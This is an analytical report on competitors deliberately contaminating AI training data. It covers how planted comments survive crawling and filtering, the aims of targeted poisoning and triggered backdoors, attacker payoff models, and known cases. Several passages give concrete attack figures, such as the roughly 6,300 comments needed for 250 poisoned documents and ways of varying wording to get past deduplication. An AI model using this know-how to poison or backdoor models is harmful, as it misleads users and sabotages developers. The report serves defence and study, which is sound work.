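# Deliberate contamination of AI training data by competitors: incentives, routes and defences

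## What it means to contaminate a rival's training data

A large language model writes by predicting the next word, which it learns to do from trillions of words that its developer mostly did not write. Most come from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a model's training data to make the model behave worse or differently. Contamination is a wider term for any deliberate spoiling of what a model takes in, either during training or when it answers a question.

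Attacks on training data predate chatbots. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Two years later, researchers showed that spam padded with words from ordinary mail could teach a spam filter to distrust those words and throw out legitimate messages. Those systems learned from a narrow stream of data, whereas a language model learns from a large part of the public web. Far more people can therefore tamper with its training data, though each controls a much smaller share of it.

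### From a web page to an answer

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on ways a stranger can put text on a web page without owning the site or breaking into it. For example, a hobbyist who publishes a dishwasher review controls the review itself, but anyone can add text through the comment box below it.

Next a crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, fetches a copy. It may belong to Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers draw on, or to a single company. OpenAI runs GPTBot to gather training text, OAI-SearchBot for its search results and ChatGPT-User to open pages when needed to answer a user's question. Anthropic divides the work among three bots in much the same way. Whoever runs the crawler decides where it goes, though the site owner can use a file called robots.txt to list what crawlers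 should leave alone. The stranger who posted the comment has no such control and cannot choose which company will collect it, since many run crawlers. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* lists crawlers from Amazon, ByteDance, Apple, OpenAI and Perplexity.

Software chosen by the developer or the archive then reduces the copy to plain text, discarding menus and similar page elements. Comments mostly survive because they are part of the page the server sends. Most automated advertisements do not, because a browser loads them afterwards by running scripts, and Graf and colleagues concluded that buying adverts would not help a poisoner.

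Filtering is the harshest stage, and here one developer has published full figures. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose web text began as 252.6 billion documents in 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language threw out 84.6% of them and left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies brought it to 9.8 billion. A last pass over repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted everything by topic and by a quality score, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. (Many of the discarded ones were repeat visits to the same page, so the odds for any given page are better than that.)

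Removing duplicates blunts the crudest attack, since a text pasted onto a thousand sites is reduced to roughly one copy. The quality score helps less. The team trained its classifier to favour text resembling good explanations and chatbot conversations, so a false claim in clean prose should score about as well as a true one. Outsiders cannot change any of these filters, but they can test planted text against those a developer publishes. Graf and colleagues estimate that a page drawn at random from Common Crawl has about a 0.13% chance of both accepting a planted comment and having that comment pass every stage.

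The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which adjusts the model's weights, billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions of the text. Only the developer controls this stage. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on chosen examples and on judgements of good and bad answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. These datasets are smaller and people check them more closely, but outsiders can still contaminate them. NIST points out that developers may deliberately gather such material from large numbers of people, any of whom could intentionally submit bad data.

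Post-training can also remove some of what a model learned in pretraining, though results differ on how much. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 7 billion weights. Three of their four kinds of attack, including one that planted a preference for one product over another, still had measurable effects after post-training. Graf and colleagues planted similar preferences at the same rate. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the preference was 19 points higher after pretraining, but less than 3 points of that increase remained after they trained the model to follow instructions.

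When someone asks the finished assistant about dishwashers, it may answer from its weights alone, or it may also search the web and use the hobbyist's page, including the comments, as it stands that day. A planted comment that reaches the assistant through this process, called retrieval, bypasses the training filters. The company behind the assistant, or its search supplier, controls which pages can appear in the results, but the site owner and commenters write what is on them.

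### Why poisoned training lasts

Retrieval changes the assistant's answer without changing the model. If the hobbyist deletes a false comment, or the assistant's operator drops the site, searches stop returning the comment once the index updates. As a rough guide to the delay, OpenAI says its search takes about 24 hours to reflect a change in a site's robots.txt file.

Deleting a poisoned document does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The document's effect is spread through weights that also hold everything else the model learned. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, which means retraining from scratch or from a saved earlier state, from approximate unlearning, in which engineers adjust the weights to cancel the influence of particular records. Exact unlearning gives the stronger guarantee but takes far more computation. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a small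 model by the standards of the leading companies, took about 47 days to train on up to 1,024 processors, not counting post-training.

Stored text also lasts. Ettinger and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 for a model published more than two and a half years later. A false edit in that copy could have reached the model even if Wikipedia's editors had quickly removed it from the site. For the same reason, a site that blocks Anthropic's training crawler can opt out only its future material, because the block does not affect copies already taken.

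One page can also do damage through both search and training. OpenAI states that if a site allows both its training crawler and its search crawler, it may use a single crawl for both purposes. A page that distorts a search answer may therefore also be used to train a later model, and correcting the answer does not delete the stored copy of the page.

### What an attacker can want

The least targeted aim is to lower the overall quality of a rival's model. An AI company might post thousands of plausible wrong answers on programming forums to make a rival's coding assistant worse at programming in general. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance tests usually catch it because the damage is widespread. Simple versions may also require control of a large share of the training data, which is difficult when the data comes from the web.

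Planting a false belief or a brand preference is a narrower form of contamination. For example, a boot maker could flood hiking sites with reports that a competitor's soles crack in frost, and a model trained on those reports would steer hikers to other brands. NIST's nearest term is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small set of inputs that the attacker chooses. Everyone who asked about the boots would get the slanted answer, while the model's general test scores would barely change.

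Training data can be slanted without adding a false statement. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed only the link between two features in a dataset. For example, in a set of 100 photographs, 50 people might smile and 50 might wear hats, with 25 photographs in each of the four combinations. An attacker could alter 20 of them, so that 10 hatless smilers and 10 unsmiling hat-wearers become 10 smilers in hats and 10 people with neither. The set would still contain 50 smiles and 50 hats, so counting each feature would not reveal the change. But the correlation between the two would rise from zero to 0.4, and an image generator trained on the set would tend to put hats on smiling people. Mohus and colleagues tested image generators and assumed that the attacker could edit the dataset before the victim received it, so their result is a warning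 about datasets from strangers more than about web comments.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a request mentions one obscure software library, and then leave out the password check. Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish, but without the trigger it produced no more gibberish than a clean model. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports a joint finding by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor.

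The remaining aim is to make a model refuse or produce nonsense on chosen topics. A publisher of tax guides might want assistants to produce gibberish whenever its guide comes up, so that readers have to buy the guide. Zhang and colleagues suggested a version of this in which a content owner poisons the training data and then puts the trigger on its own pages, so that a model that retrieves them can't produce anything useful. The mechanism is a backdoor, but ordinary users set it off just by asking about the topic, so complaints will start early, whereas a backdoor with a secret trigger can go unnoticed until the attacker uses it.

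### What only looks like poisoning

Bad data can harm a model without anyone having planted it. Model collapse is the decline that sets in when developers train successive models on text that earlier models wrote. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data of each round as a mixture:

D<sub>t</sub> = (1 − λ<sub>t</sub>) D<sub>0</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>

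Each new model trains on a mix of human writing (D<sub>0</sub>) and the current model's output (p<sub>t</sub>), where λ<sub>t</sub> is the share of machine text. Each model overproduces common patterns and underproduces rare ones, and the loss compounds as the next model learns from its output. With no human text (λ = 1), the output eventually narrows to a single outcome. Keeping enough human text in every round holds off the decline. Xie and Hu make the usual distinction between poisoning, which involves an adversary, and collapse, which comes from drift. By that distinction, a company that flooded a rival's sources with machine text to cause collapse would be poisoning the rival's data.

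Researchers also use "contamination" for test questions that leak into training text. Unlike a rival's sabotage, these leaks make a model look better than it is. Ettinger and colleagues built a tool to remove such questions from their data, and they warn that leaks can make a worthless training method look as effective as a sound one.

Honest self-promotion is not contamination. A boot maker that publishes accurate test results under its own name, laid out so that AI systems can easily quote them, is advertising. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO). It becomes contamination when the claims are false or the author poses as somebody else.

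### Who competes with whom

An AI developer that poisons pages on the open web to harm a rival must keep track of them and filter them out of its own training data, because its own crawler collects the same pages. If the rival trains on answers from the developer's model, the developer can target the rival more precisely by altering the answers it sends them.

Sellers can compete with each other by contaminating the training data of a model that none of them owns. Zhang and colleagues observe that companies have a financial interest in getting chatbots to recommend their products. The developer has no part in the sellers' rivalry, but its model gives users bad advice as a result.

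Publishers are in conflict with AI developers over readers and the unpaid use of publishers' work. They also own their pages, so they have more control over them than a commenter does. States compete to influence public opinion, and they can use a model that millions of people consult to spread propaganda. Graf and colleagues modelled their attack on propaganda campaigns, but targeted crawlers instead of human readers.

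### Four questions for any case

1. Whose model is it? It may belong to the attacker's target or to a third party.
2. What did the person who placed the material intend?
3. Which channel did the material take: pretraining, post-training or retrieval?
4. What changed? It may be the model itself or only the answers it gives while a certain page is online, and the change should fit one of the four aims if somebody meant it.

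Suppose a kettle maker pays an agency to post 400 comments on cooking sites, all saying that a competitor's kettles leak. Within a week, a popular assistant run by an AI company with no part in the dispute is warning shoppers off the competitor. With web search switched off, the assistant doesn't criticise those kettles, so the comments are affecting its answers through retrieval and nobody has poisoned the model yet. This is still deliberate contamination aimed at planting a false belief, and the agency's invoice would show the intent. The assistant's operator can remove the pages from its search results the same day, and should also keep them out of the next training set.

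Training data can also be polluted by accident. Suppose an AI company's new model writes worse Icelandic than the old one, and its engineers suspect a rival. They trace the problem to a great many machine-translated pages that a website operator published to earn advertising money, not to affect language models. Pretraining on these pages changed the weights of the company's own model, so repair will be slow, but no rival is responsible. A language with little text on the web is easy to swamp, which, as Graf and colleagues point out, makes deliberate attacks on such languages easier too.

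Intention is the hardest of the four to establish. The Icelandic pages would read the same if a rival had paid for them, so distinguishing the two cases would require evidence from outside the text about who paid and who stood to gain.

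## Deciding who would gain from it

Proof of who paid for a planted text may never turn up, but a defender can still work out who had a reason to pay. From an attacker's point of view, contamination pays if

q(sD − H) > C + πF

- q is the chance that it works. The material has to get collected, pass the filters and still affect the finished model's answers.
- D is what the rival then loses, in customers, contracts and engineers' time.
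- s is the share of D that the attacker captures.
- H is what the attacker loses from the same poison, usually because its own model takes it in too.
- C is the cost of writing and placing the material.
- π is the chance of getting caught and F is what that would cost, so πF is the expected penalty. F covers fines and damages, and also lost customers and whatever the rival does in return.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is considering flooding programming forums with wrong answers to spoil a rival's coding assistant. It gives the plan a one-in-five chance of success (q = 0.2). Success would cost the rival $50 million (D), a quarter of which would reach the attacker as new business (s = 0.25). The attacker's own assistant learns from the same forums, which would cost the attacker $10 million (H). The posts cost $0.1 million (C), and a 5% chance of a $40 million scandal adds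 an expected penalty of $2 million (πF).

If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains $12.5 million but loses $10 million (H), a net gain of $2.5 million. With a one-in-five chance of success, the expected gain is $0.5 million. The plan costs $2.1 million, so its expected loss is $1.6 million. If the attacker can deliver the wrong answers only to the rival, H falls to zero, the expected gain rises to $2.5 million, and the plan has an expected profit of $0.4 million.

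That profit is small. With these numbers, $2 million of harm to the attacker itself would eliminate it. The plan would still be profitable if the posts cost twice as much, but not if the chance of getting caught rose from 5% to 7%.

The test is rough because it treats q, D and π as independent, and they aren't. Poison that costs a rival $50 million is more likely to lead to an investigation than poison that costs it $50,000. The test also assumes that the attacker hurts itself only when the plan works, but a rival with better filters could avoid the poison while the attacker's own model is damaged.

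### Why anyone would harm a rival

The economics of sabotage between competitors began with the study of office politics. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, the economist Lazear (1989) studied firms that reward workers by comparing them with each other. A worker in such a firm can get ahead by doing better or by making a colleague do worse. Lazear argued that narrower pay gaps reduce the temptation to undermine colleagues.

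*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys the work that followed. In the standard model, a contestant's expected payoff is the loser's prize, plus the chance of winning times the gap between the two prizes, minus the cost of effort and sabotage. That cost includes hiding the sabotage (C in the payoff test) and any punishment for it (πF). Contestants add sabotage until the cost of a little more would equal the gain, so a wider prize gap leads to more sabotage. Football gives some support for this, since fouls increased when Spain's league raised the reward for a win from two points to three.

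AI developers are in this position when a customer picks only one of them. If a bank wants a single coding assistant for 10,000 programmers, the runner-up gets nothing. The contest model fits less well where the prize can shrink. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a variant in which contestants divide what they jointly produce, so a saboteur gets a larger share of a smaller total. If bad answers put programmers off coding assistants, the attacker also loses sales, and that loss belongs in H even if the attacker's own AI model is uncontaminated.

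In contests of three or more, the strongest player tends to attract the most sabotage, because a player who expects the strongest to beat everyone else gains nothing by hurting the rest. In data from judo, where referees penalise moves that only block an opponent's attack, lower-ranked fighters used such moves more, and used them more against higher-ranked opponents. By that reasoning, the leading AI developer is the natural target and those just behind it are the natural suspects. But Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, describes an elimination contest in which the strongest player may be the only saboteur, because it has the most to gain from choosing whom it meets next.

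### Rivals who gain without paying

When one firm cripples another, the victim's customers don't all go to the saboteur. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied this problem among lobbyists and concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. Amegashie explains that a contestant who works harder keeps the whole benefit, while one who weakens a particular opponent also helps all the others. The more contestants there are, the less each gains from sabotage, and with enough of them nobody attempts it.

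A recent model of competition between AI firms makes it possible to put a figure on s. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study when such firms should share data, and poisoning doesn't come into it. They do need a rule for how customers choose, and they use a standard one, in which a firm's market share is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all firms. Attractiveness rises with the accuracy of the firm's model. If one firm's model gets worse under this rule, the others pick up its lost customers in proportion to their size, so

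s = attacker's market share ÷ (1 − victim's market share)

With five equal developers, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, the value used above. A sixth equal developer lowers it to 0.2, and even the selective version of the plan then loses money. With only two developers, the attacker gets everything.

| Who takes in the poison | Developers | s | H | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
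| Everyone | 5 equal | 0.25 | $10m | $0.5m | $2.1m |
| Only the rival | 5 equal | 0.25 | 0 | $2.5m | $2.1m |
| Only the rival | 6 equal | 0.20 | 0 | $2.0m | $2.1m |
| Only the rival | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | $10.0m | $2.1m |

The formula probably overstates the attacker's gain, because D includes repair costs, which don't benefit any competitor, and because some disappointed customers will give up on AI products or turn to a firm outside the group. It also assumes that customers spread evenly, but some products are much closer substitutes than others. A small developer that makes the obvious alternative to the victim's coding assistant could gain far more than its overall market share suggests, so a defender should calculate s separately for each product.

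### Poison that the attacker takes in too

Every crawler can collect the forum posts in the example. If the posts make all the assistants worse in the same proportion, no firm gains market share. In the formula used by Colin-Mourre and colleagues, dividing every firm's attractiveness by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, provided customers have nowhere else to go. But every firm earns less because its product is worse. An attacker can therefore profit from poisoning public data only if it is harmed less than the other firms.

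Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a firm can profit from a burden that it also bears. In their model, a dominant firm competes with small firms. A strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its usual output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. The small firms need not go out of business. One of the paper's examples is an industry-wide wage contract, which raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machinery.

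The AI equivalent would be a developer with excellent filters that contaminates the web for everybody. It would have no free riders, because all its competitors would be losing customers at once. If the poison cost four equal rivals $12.5 million each and left the attacker unharmed, the attacker could gain up to the whole $50 million. At a one-in-five chance, the expected gain would be up to $10 million, far more than from the selective attack in the example.

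The attacker's filters would have to be close to perfect. The attacker could filter out a list of the pages it planted, but the list would miss many of the quotations, summaries and translations that other people make of those pages. The attacker would also have to keep the pages out of its own assistant's web searches. The list is also evidence that engineers who maintain the filter can see and a court can demand, so the attacker lowers H only by raising π.

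The theory fits AI poorly in other ways. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional work on raising rivals' costs is about variable costs, which grow with every unit sold. A developer that has to clean its data and retrain pays mostly once, however many questions the new model answers. That cost gives it little reason to charge more per answer, though a large enough cost could keep a small developer out of the market. Salop and Scheffman also see an advantage in benefiting immediately. Poison in pretraining data has no effect until the rival trains and releases another model, and by then the rival may have changed its sources or filters.

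All this makes channels that reach only one rival more tempting. A developer can alter the answers it gives to a company that is copying its model. A website can show false pages to one company's crawler, and a data supplier can poison the data it sells to a single customer. H is close to zero in each case. But few people have access to such a channel, so a victim who finds the poison has a short list of suspects.

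Companies that sell ordinary products can gain even more easily. The boot maker that plants false reports of cracked soles trains no model, so its H is small even on the open web, and its s is large because shops carry only two leading brands. If the reports had a one-in-five chance of costing the other brand $2 million, and half of that went to the boot maker, the attempt would be worth $200,000. A few hundred forum posts should cost much less. The boot maker would still do itself some harm, since stories about cracked soles may put people off new boots altogether.

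Chowdhury and Gürtler cite advertisements in which the soup company Progresso pointed out that its competitor Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate. The campaign cut Campbell's US soup sales by 4% to 5%. This was open advertising and involved no AI, but it gives some idea of what a planted claim could be worth if AI assistants repeated it. By this measure, sellers have a stronger motive than AI developers to plant falsehoods on the public web.

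### Exposure and retaliation

The likely penalty affects how much people sabotage their rivals, at least in sport and in the laboratory. Amegashie describes a study of 1,422 judo fights from before and after a 2009 rule change that reduced the penalty for illegal blocking. Blocking rose considerably after the change. In a laboratory contest, players sabotaged each other less when the experimenters revealed who had done it, even though the saboteurs faced no fine.

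Exposure would hurt an AI developer more than it would hurt those players. Its customers rely on it to handle data honestly, and many of its engineers could easily find work elsewhere. A rival can also retaliate on suspicion alone, by poisoning something in return or cutting off the suspect's access to its models. Both companies then have to spend more on filtering. A developer that expects to compete with the same few firms for years should count that spending as part of F, whereas a front company set up for a single campaign has much less to lose.

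### Formal models of poisoning between rivals

Most mathematical work on poisoning ignores market competition. In a typical example, *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Samavi, 2019), an attacker injects bad data and a defender filters it, but they aren't competing for customers. Samavi proved that no fixed pair of strategies is stable, since one side can always do better by changing, and proposed that the defender vary its filtering at random. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) is closer to this report's subject. It studies someone who reports a dataset to a learner whose interests differ from their own, but treats this as a separate problem from poisoning.

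The nearest match is Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*. They imagine competing firms that train a model together without showing each other their data. Each firm sends an update to a central server, which averages the updates and returns the result. In the simplest version, the firms are trying to estimate an average, and each firm's reward is

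(average squared error of the other firms) − λ × (its own squared error)

where λ is the weight it puts on being right itself. A firm can add noise or bias to what it sends. When the server returns the shared result, the firm subtracts its own distortion and keeps a clean copy, so its H is zero.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this game has no stable outcome in which every firm's distortion stays within limits. As long as the other firms give the shared result any weight, a firm gains by distorting its contribution a little more. Eventually the shared result is worthless, and each firm might as well work alone.

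A fine can fix this. The server charges each firm in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average message, and divides the proceeds among the others. Honesty then becomes a stable outcome, and honest firms can expect to break even. The fine can be quite small, because each firm's message is only a fraction of the average. With five firms, the charge per unit of squared distance need only exceed one fifteenth of what a firm gains per unit of its competitors' error. Dorner and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwriting and classify tweets, and found that with a large enough fine, the best strategy was to add almost no noise.

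The paper's second remedy, for cases where nobody can collect money, is to have the server send a noisier result to any firm whose message looks suspicious. This works only on firms that use the shared result, because a firm that ignores it can send unlimited noise without losing anything. On the web, the equivalent would be a developer that licenses all its training text and never crawls public pages. Contaminating the web would not harm that developer's own model, so a defender should ask what each suspect trains on.

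Dorner and colleagues' remedy applies less well to web data than their account of the problem does. Their server knows which firm sent each message and can charge that firm. Nobody keeps such records for the web, where a forum post may come from anyone. The attacker is also worse off there, because removing a false post's effect from its own model is harder than subtracting a known number from an average.

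### What is on record

As of December 2026, a news search found no case or accusation of one model developer poisoning public content to harm another. The search did not cover incident databases or Chinese-language sources, which may contain one. *What Is AI Poisoning?* (Erickson, 2025), a guide from the software company Oracle, lists competitors among possible poisoners, but the attacks it describes are demonstrations by security firms.

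Developers accuse each other of copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that one such campaign involved more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July 2026 the Chinese government accused American companies of much the same thing, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

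Some people who work for AI companies may be poisoning web data, though apparently not on their employers' behalf. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to faulty code for AI crawlers to collect. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Their stated motive is to damage machine intelligence in general, and the faulty code reaches any company whose crawler collects it, quite possibly including their own. Reddit's r/poison group doesn't target a particular developer either. It has 46,000 followers and, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

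The closest precedent between competitors comes from antivirus software. In 2015, two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow security company, told Reuters that the company had secretly tricked rival products into treating harmless files as malicious. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* names Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and some of their customers reportedly lost important files. Dark Reading's *Reuters* puts the alleged peak between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky Lab denied the allegations, and its chief executive said the company had itself been a victim of such tricks.

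Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, said both companies had run experiments to expose antivirus makers who blindly accepted malware reports from rivals. The same false report might therefore be a test or an attack, depending on what its sender wanted. If the allegations are true, the scheme was selective and did Kaspersky little harm, since it would have known which files were harmless. But the former employees also said that part of the motive was revenge on smaller rivals for copying Kaspersky's software, and the payoff test doesn't account for revenge. AI developers now accuse each other of copying on a large scale, so a defender shouldn't assume that an attack must make commercial sense.

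Google planted false search results to test its long-held suspicion that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results, and in 2011 it made the accusation public. Search Engine Land's *Google* reports that it made up about 100 searches that hardly anybody would type and placed a page of its choosing at the top of its own results for each. One was the nonsense word "hiybbprqag", which Google said proved the copying, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*. Microsoft replied, in Time's *Search Engine Fight* (2011), that Google had pulled a "spy-novelesque stunt" and that Bing used data from consenting customers as one input among many. The planted results did almost no harm to Google's own users, since so few would see them, and Google wanted the publicity.

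### Rare or undetected

The lack of cases could mean that developers seldom poison the web to hurt each other, or that nobody notices when they do.

The incentives favour the first explanation. Poisoning public data tends to hurt the company that does it, and if the attack harms one rival, the attacker's other rivals also benefit. A long campaign also needs staff, who may leave and talk about it. The Kaspersky allegations came from former employees within a few years of when the activity supposedly peaked. AI developers also seem willing to accuse a rival when they believe they have evidence.

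Copying is easier to catch than poisoning, though. Anthropic could count accounts and exchanges in its own records, whereas a developer that collects a false forum post gets no record of who paid for it. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that sabotage is rarely recorded outside sport, so economists who study it rely heavily on laboratory experiments and football matches. Ordinary performance tests can also miss a planted belief or a backdoor, and a developer that found one might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers.

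How strongly the absence of public cases counts as evidence against such campaigns depends on how often they would be discovered. Suppose there had been five. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stayed hidden would be about 3%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be about 59%. The absence of public cases is therefore evidence against many crude attacks, but only weak evidence against a few careful ones.

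Indiscriminate poisoning of the open web is more likely to be rare than to be going unnoticed, because competitors have little incentive to do it and no cases are known. They have more incentive to poison data that reaches only one rival, and outsiders would be less likely to see it. The lack of known cases is therefore little reassurance to a developer that buys data from a supplier or trains on a competitor's outputs.

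## Estimating whether planted web text reaches a model and what it changes

The payoff test started with q, the chance that contamination works. For text on the open web, q combines the inclusion probability (the chance that a planted item ends up in the final training set) with the chance that the item still affects the model after training. Researchers have measured both, but usually in separate experiments with different text. For example, the widely quoted finding that 250 documents can poison a model applies to documents already in the training set.

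### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could alter well-known datasets.

One attack was to buy expired domains. The publisher of a large image dataset often can't distribute the pictures because of cost, privacy or copyright, so it releases a list of links with captions and leaves users to download the pictures. Some of the domains on the list later expire. Anyone who buys one controls the pictures that later users download from it, though not the captions. In each of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images. They bought six domains per dataset, answered every request with an error message, and counted more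 than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned.

That would have been enough to do harm. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of one dataset and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other route was to edit Wikipedia just before its text is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes complete copies of its text twice a month. The copying runs through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a false edit to be copied before an editor removed it. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of past edits and how quickly editors had reversed the bad ones. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a single copy. Across the other languages they checked, the median was 8.2%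 and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below those figures.

The expired-domain route is now harder to use. Six of the datasets have added cryptographic hashes (fingerprints of the original files), which the most popular download tool can check. But checking them discards a lot of data. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others failed because websites resize and recompress images. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used this route on two of the datasets and found none.

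For language models, the bigger change is in their training data. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, an influential model from 2018. According to Graf and colleagues, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. A well-timed attack on Wikipedia could still plant hundreds of thousands of documents, far more than some attacks need. But about 97% of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, and an attacker has no list of the pages the developer will keep.

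### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues devised a method, HalfLife, for estimating the inclusion probability of text that strangers add to other people's pages. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which applies only to what got through the step before:

P(included) = P(page accepts planted text) × P(text survives crawling and extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for the code of known comment systems. To avoid harming real sites, they edited archived pages instead of posting on live ones. They replaced the existing comments with a planted question and answer that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters that the Olmo 3 team used. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the most common platform, and confirmed that a comment typed into the form reached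 the extracted text.

| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the final figure is about one page in 750, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

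The wording of a planted comment makes little difference to whether it passes the filters, because they evaluate the whole page. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, and the survival rate did not significantly improve. Better writing therefore does little to raise an attacker's odds, but developers can't rely on a quality filter to catch one bad comment under a good article.

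Removing duplicate documents made no difference either, because the same comment under two articles leaves two different documents. The simulation compared only whole documents, so it did not test Olmo 3's later pass over repeated passages. That pass should catch identical comments, but an attacker could get round it by varying the wording.

To get n planted documents into the training set, an attacker has to try about n/p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. For 250 documents,

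250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

With the introduction's figure of 0.15%, it would be about 167,000. Both numbers overstate the work, because 96.6% of those pages have no comments. An attacker who skips them has to post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ 0.719 ÷ 0.055), which automated spammers could easily do.

Some of them would fail, however. HalfLife treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but many sites require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% let people post without one. If an attacker used only those pages, and they passed the filters as often as the rest, the chance for a random page would fall to about 0.03% and the 250 documents would require about 820,000 pages. Spam filters and moderators would stop more comments. A comment also has to be online when the crawler visits, and crawlers don't visit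 every page in every crawl.

The estimate also depends on a single open pipeline, Olmo 3's. The leading companies don't publish theirs, which may be stricter or may keep pages that Olmo 3's filters remove. Applying the method to a particular developer therefore means keeping the formula but replacing the numbers. The developer can do this with its own filters in an afternoon, but an outsider who claims that a rival has poisoned a model doesn't have access to those filters and should give a range of estimates.

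### Why buying advertisements fails

Advertising networks also let strangers put content on other people's pages, and they reach far more pages. Graf and colleagues checked over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

Some crawlers do run the scripts that load advertisements, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but about three quarters of them showed the advert in a separate frame, which browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading. Only 5.6% of slots put any text into the page itself, and that text was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, with none from advertisers.

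The study left out sponsored articles and banners that a publisher places by hand. Their text is part of the page, so it is probably as likely to survive as the rest of the article. But the publisher has to accept each one, so buying thousands of them would be slow, expensive and easy to trace.

### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

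The measure of success was perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. Output becomes noticeably worse when the trigger raises perplexity by about 50. The attack didn't work with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no harder to poison, though it should have been about 20 times harder if the share were what counted. One likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

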